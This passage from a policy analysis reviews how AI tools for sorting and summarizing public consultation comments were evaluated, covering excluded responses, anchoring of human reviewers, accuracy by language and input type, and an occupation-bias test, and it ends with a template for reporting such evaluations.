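In *Testing Artificial Intelligence Tools to Streamline the Public Comment-Review Process*, Parker, Miracle and colleagues at PNNL (2024) asked several models to divide letters into separate comments and categorize them. Agencies typically receive these letters as text, Word or PDF files. The paper shows one success and one failure. In the failure, every model picked out email headers, signatures and contact details instead of the writer's argument, although the letter resembled others that the models had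 handled well. The researchers warn that a tool can miss a relevant comment because of the file's type or encoding, but they don't measure how often this happens.

The last of these evaluations, *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models summarize a comment differently depending on who appears to have written it.

| Evaluation | Material | Languages | Attachments and images |
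|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Transport | About 9,100 responses, plus 720 from live consultations | No results for languages other than English | Not reported |
| Makinson and colleagues | Six questions from a Scottish consultation | Not reported | Not reported |
| Incubator for AI | 87,738 responses to 17 questions | Not reported | Not reported |
| Majumder and colleagues | 19,109 tips | Several, but no separate results | Not reported |
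| Parker and colleagues | Letters about environmental reviews | No comparison of languages | File type named as a possible cause of missed content |
| Kim and colleagues | 182 comments | English only | Text extracted from all formats, with OCR where needed |

None of these evaluations gives an error rate for photographs or for any language other than English, so an agency that expects either will have to run its own test. The CDO Council's earlier pilot did not cover attachments and left them for future work.

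### What the evaluators removed

Good evaluations make exclusions easy to find. Imbue published a count for each filter, and Najera and colleagues listed the 22 comments they couldn't use. Kim and colleagues state that they kept only English comments of at least 50 words. They started with 9,438 comments and removed 6,923 near-duplicates. The length filter then removed 498, about a fifth of what remained. The length filter is reasonable for a study of summaries, since a 20-word comment hardly needs one, but the results don't apply to comments under 50 words.

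The way evaluators calculate a score can exclude some responses. F1 is undefined when neither the tool nor the reviewer finds a theme in a response, so both Consult evaluations leave such responses out. Suppose someone typed "see attached" and put their whole argument in a PDF. A reviewer who saw only the typed words would probably agree with the tool that they contained no theme. The response would then be left out, and F1 would stay the same even though the tool had missed the argument. Neither evaluation shows that this happened, but if it did, readers couldn't detect it from the published scores.

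Tests with paid participants can also remove people who would count in a real consultation. The Department for Transport dropped 11% of one dataset because workers failed attention checks. A public consultation has no such check, and an agency can't discard a response because its author was careless.

### What the human reviewers saw

The Department for Transport's 0.75 comes from what it calls a blind test, in which people labelled the responses without seeing the tool's labels. The department reports a higher F1, 0.93, from live consultations, where social researchers looked at the tool's labels for 720 responses to seven questions and changed the ones they disagreed with. The department then compared the original labels with the corrected ones.

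People who start from a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, a risk known as anchoring, which the department acknowledges. Anchoring may not explain the whole difference between 0.75 and 0.93, because the two tests used different questions and different people, but the Kharkiv survey suggests that it matters. In that survey, agreement between the tool and a researcher who corrected its labels was 0.92 (Cohen's kappa), while agreement between two researchers was only 0.75. On a question from another consultation, researchers who had worked without the tool's labels agreed with each other more (0.77) than with the tool (0.60).

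The 0.75 figure estimates how closely the tool would match an analyst working independently, and the 0.93 figure indicates how much a reviewer would correct. An agency that plans to publish the tool's labels unchecked should use the 0.75 figure.

In the Scottish and benefits evaluations of Consult, reviewers always saw the tool's labels. In the Scottish evaluation, a single reviewer checked each response, took a median of 23 seconds, and left the labels unchanged for 60% of responses. Makinson and colleagues recommended using two reviewers per response in future.

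For 17,000 responses in the benefits evaluation, reviewers started from Consult's labels and edited them. Two reviewers gave identical labels 65% of the time, while a single reviewer left Consult's labels unchanged 73% of the time. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult was closer to the reviewers than they were to each other. But two people who edit the same draft will usually differ more from each other than from the draft, even if the draft is no better than what either would have written alone. If each reviewer independently changed the labels on a random 27% of responses, both would leave the labels unchanged on only 53%. A fairer comparison would have people label some responses from scratch.

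An evaluation that treats past human decisions as the correct answers can also reward a model for repeating human mistakes. Majumder and colleagues scored their model against the EPA's past decisions about where each tip belonged, and they caution that those decisions may contain biases or inconsistencies. If staff had misunderstood some tips in Spanish, a model that learned to make the same mistakes would get credit for them.

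### Looking for results by kind of input

#### The language result for the transport tool

The Department for Transport checked whether its tool was less accurate for some groups of people. It ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding the others constant, using about 1,200 Prolific participants' answers to three questions. For the 129 participants whose main language was not English, F1 was 0.01 lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. The standard error was 0.02, so the data are consistent with anything from a drop of about 0.05 to a gain of about 0.03. A large loss of accuracy is therefore unlikely for people like these.

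But as the department points out, taking part in Prolific surveys suggests a minimum level of English and technical skill. People who struggle to write a paragraph in English are unlikely to sign up for paid surveys in it. Only seven participants had no formal qualifications and only 11 were aged 70 or over, so the department couldn't analyse either group separately.

The regression therefore shows how well the tool labels the English of fairly proficient second-language speakers, but not how well it would handle a comment in Spanish, or in English by someone still learning it. The human labels may also be wrong, because a labeller and the tool could both misunderstand the same unusual phrase.

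#### Disability and campaign responses

The benefits evaluation compared results by disability, an obvious choice for a consultation on disability benefits. F1 was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for people who didn't. The Incubator for AI doesn't report results by language or say how responses sent by letter or email were handled.

It also checked whether the list of themes left out disabled people's concerns. Reviewers marked 4.4% of responses in both groups "None of the above", the label for responses that raised a point not on the list. An agency could use the same check to compare languages. If Spanish comments get this label three times as often as English ones, the list probably reflects what English speakers wrote.

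The tool may not give this warning. In the Scottish consultation, reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times and Consult used it 47 times. Reviewers later felt that the longer list of themes Consult had condensed into its proposed list covered most of the missing points. Even so, a tool that seldom uses "Other" will tend to force an unusual comment into an existing category or find no reason in it.

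An annex to the benefits evaluation contains a result that the headline score doesn't show. A campaign website had collected responses to three of the questions. Consult's first F1 scores on those responses were about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. Their low agreement suggests the themes may have been unclear. In a later round with one reviewer per response, F1 rose to 0.86. The Incubator for AI doesn't explain the rise, though a revised list of themes could account for it.

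#### The tips that nobody would read

Majumder and colleagues report that their system raised the accuracy of sorting tips from 31.8% to 82.4%. The EPA's existing rules sent most tips to its Criminal Division, including many that belonged to the Civil Division or were irrelevant. The new system does worse on one important group, criminal tips. The share of these that go straight to the right division fell from 98.5% to 79.2%. Staff can redirect a tip that reaches the wrong division, so most of these errors would cause delay.

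Relevant tips that the system discards are a greater concern, because nobody would read them. The researchers estimate that it would discard about 101 a year. They examined 159 such errors from their tests and found that many were conspiracy theories, incoherent messages or disputes between neighbours, while a few were serious. They grouped the errors by subject, not language, so a reader can't tell whether the system discards relevant Spanish tips more often than English ones.

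The EPA could answer this by having bilingual staff check a sample of discarded tips. It could also use a more cautious threshold. The researchers estimate that one such threshold would lose only eight relevant tips a year but require staff to read about twice as many irrelevant ones.

### The same comment from a different person

Kim and colleagues ran a paired test in which only the supposed writer changed. They took 182 comments on two environmental proposals, removed details that identified the writers, and introduced each comment with an invented name and occupation, such as Mary Miller, a financial analyst, or Hung Nguyen, a street vendor. Eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta then produced over 106,000 summaries.

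Occupation was the only characteristic with a consistent effect. When a comment was attributed to a street vendor, summaries preserved about 1% less of its meaning, by the study's measure, and used language about 0.7 of a school grade simpler. Their tone was slightly more positive. All eight models showed the loss of meaning. Gender had no detectable effect, and differences by race depended on which names the researchers used.

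The average effect was small, but some summaries were much worse. One model summarized a comment in detail when no name or occupation was attached. When the same comment was attributed to a "street vendor", the summary said that the writer had provided no further substantive feedback. An official who read only that summary would not learn what the writer had argued.

The team also added two to two and a half spelling and grammar mistakes per 100 words to the less well-written comments, which had a negligible effect on the summaries. The strength and organization of the argument mattered more than spelling. Kim and colleagues conclude that agencies probably don't need to correct comments before summarizing them, and they expect the same to hold for comments from non-native English speakers.

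The evidence for that last expectation is indirect. Software inserted the mistakes by fixed rules, about half as often as earlier research found mistakes among native speakers. Someone who thinks in Spanish may choose a misleading word or structure a sentence differently, which can obscure the meaning more than a missing "the". The study also excluded comments in other languages, so it provides no evidence about them.

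The measure of meaning compares the overall content of two texts, but Kim and colleagues note that it doesn't test whether a summary is logically faithful to the original. A summary that left out the word "not" could score almost as well as a correct one. An agency that copies the experiment should have people check whether each summary keeps the commenter's position.

### What has changed since the test

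An evaluation describes one version of a system. The Department for Transport had to rewrite and retest its prompts when it changed models during development. It says the model is from Google's Gemini family but doesn't give the version, so an outside reader can't tell whether the tool now runs on the model that scored 0.75. The official record for Consult lists GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Kim and colleagues had to replace one of their eight models partway through the study because its developer had retired it.

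A newer model may be better at reading Spanish or photographs, so an old score can understate current performance as well as overstate it. The failure on PNNL's letter involved models from 2024 and earlier, so it is weak evidence of how current models would handle the letter. But the cause may have been the way the software passed the letter to the models, which a newer model wouldn't necessarily fix.

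The comments can change too. The Department for Work and Pensions began testing Consult before its consultation had closed, so later responses might have differed from those in the test. After the deadline, a reviewer checked 200 responses to each of the 17 questions, and F1 was 0.849, slightly higher than before. Other agencies could copy this check with little effort. To test rare inputs, they would need to add extra examples of each kind.

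PNNL's work shows why a test should resemble actual use. Parker and colleagues trained a model to recognize which sentences in a letter were comments. Its accuracy rose significantly when the training sentences resembled those in the test. One version correctly labeled 91% of the comments but only 17% of the other sentences. Keeping too much is safer for an agency than losing comments, but staff would have to sort through the extra sentences.

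### The case for narrow tests

Developers can reasonably reply that no evaluation covers everything. If a tool labels only typed English answers, and people read everything else, then it should be tested on typed English answers. Adding Tigrinya letters would raise the cost without measuring how well the tool does its job. The evaluation only needs to state that it covers typed English answers alone, and the agency has to use the tool only on those.

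Human analysts are also a less reliable standard than they may seem. On the questions where the Department for Transport could compare the two, kappa was 0.52 between people and 0.56 between people and the tool. In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to three questions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports that they chose the same themes only 62% of the time. They also made 29 procedural errors in 1,200 responses, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place. A tool that matches human analysts 75% of the time may be doing as well as anyone could.

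This argument is strongest for disagreements about interpretation. Two analysts may reasonably differ over whether a complaint about rent is also a complaint about fairness. A blank page where a letter should be is a different kind of error, because any analyst who opened the file would notice it.

Manual analysis can leave people out too. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends building the list of themes from 100 to 200 responses, and analysts of very large consultations sometimes label only a sample. The department's tool has the advantage of processing every typed answer it receives.

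A random sample, though, gives every response the same chance of selection, including the handwritten ones that a pipeline unable to read handwriting would exclude. Analysts who draw a handwritten response will also see that they need to deal with it. Sampling still misses rare concerns. In the department's example, staff read 120 of 5,000 responses to check the tool's themes, assuming that each main theme appears in at least 5% of responses. A sample of that size has a 30% chance of missing a concern that appears in only 1%. The tool searches for rare themes separately, which may catch some of these concerns.

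Narrow testing is easier to defend when the agency uses some of the savings to handle the kinds of responses the test left out. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50–70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, or roughly £40,000 to £70,000. Translating and reading a few hundred of these responses would probably cost much less. It would also help the agency meet any legal duty to consider them, which a good F1 score on other people's comments would not.

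### A one-page reporting template

An agency or developer can publish the following page alongside any headline score. The entries describe the invented example of 10,000 comments used earlier, with some details added. "Not tested" and "not counted" are acceptable answers, because the reader then knows what to ask about.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Label each comment as supporting the rule, opposing it or unclear. Staff use the totals in a published summary. |
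| System and test date | Exact model version, prompt version 3 and OCR software version. Tested 4–8 May 2026. |
| Material received | 10,000 comments: 9,750 in English text, 200 in Spanish text, 50 image-only. |
| Removed before labelling | None. List each filter here with the number it removed. |
| Content the model did not receive | Pictures inside Word files. Not counted. |
| Test sample | Random samples of 100 English and 50 Spanish comments, and all 50 image-only comments. |
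| Human reference | Two people labelled each comment from the original file, without seeing the model's label. Spanish speakers labelled the Spanish comments. |
| Agreement between people | Cohen's kappa of 0.74 for English, 0.70 for Spanish and 0.68 for image-only comments. |
| Accuracy by kind of input | English 95% (95% interval 88.8–97.8%). Spanish 80% (67.0–88.8%). Image-only 40% (all checked). |
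| Overall accuracy | 94.4%, weighted by the number of comments of each kind. |
| Most common serious error | Comments opposing the rule labelled as supporting it, mainly from photographed letters. |
| Handled by people | All 50 image-only comments, and every Spanish comment on which two automatic labels differed. |
| Not tested | Other languages, audio, and charts inside documents. |
| When to test again | After any change of model, prompt or OCR software, or when a new kind of input appears. |
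| Contact | A named person who can answer questions and correct a wrong label. |
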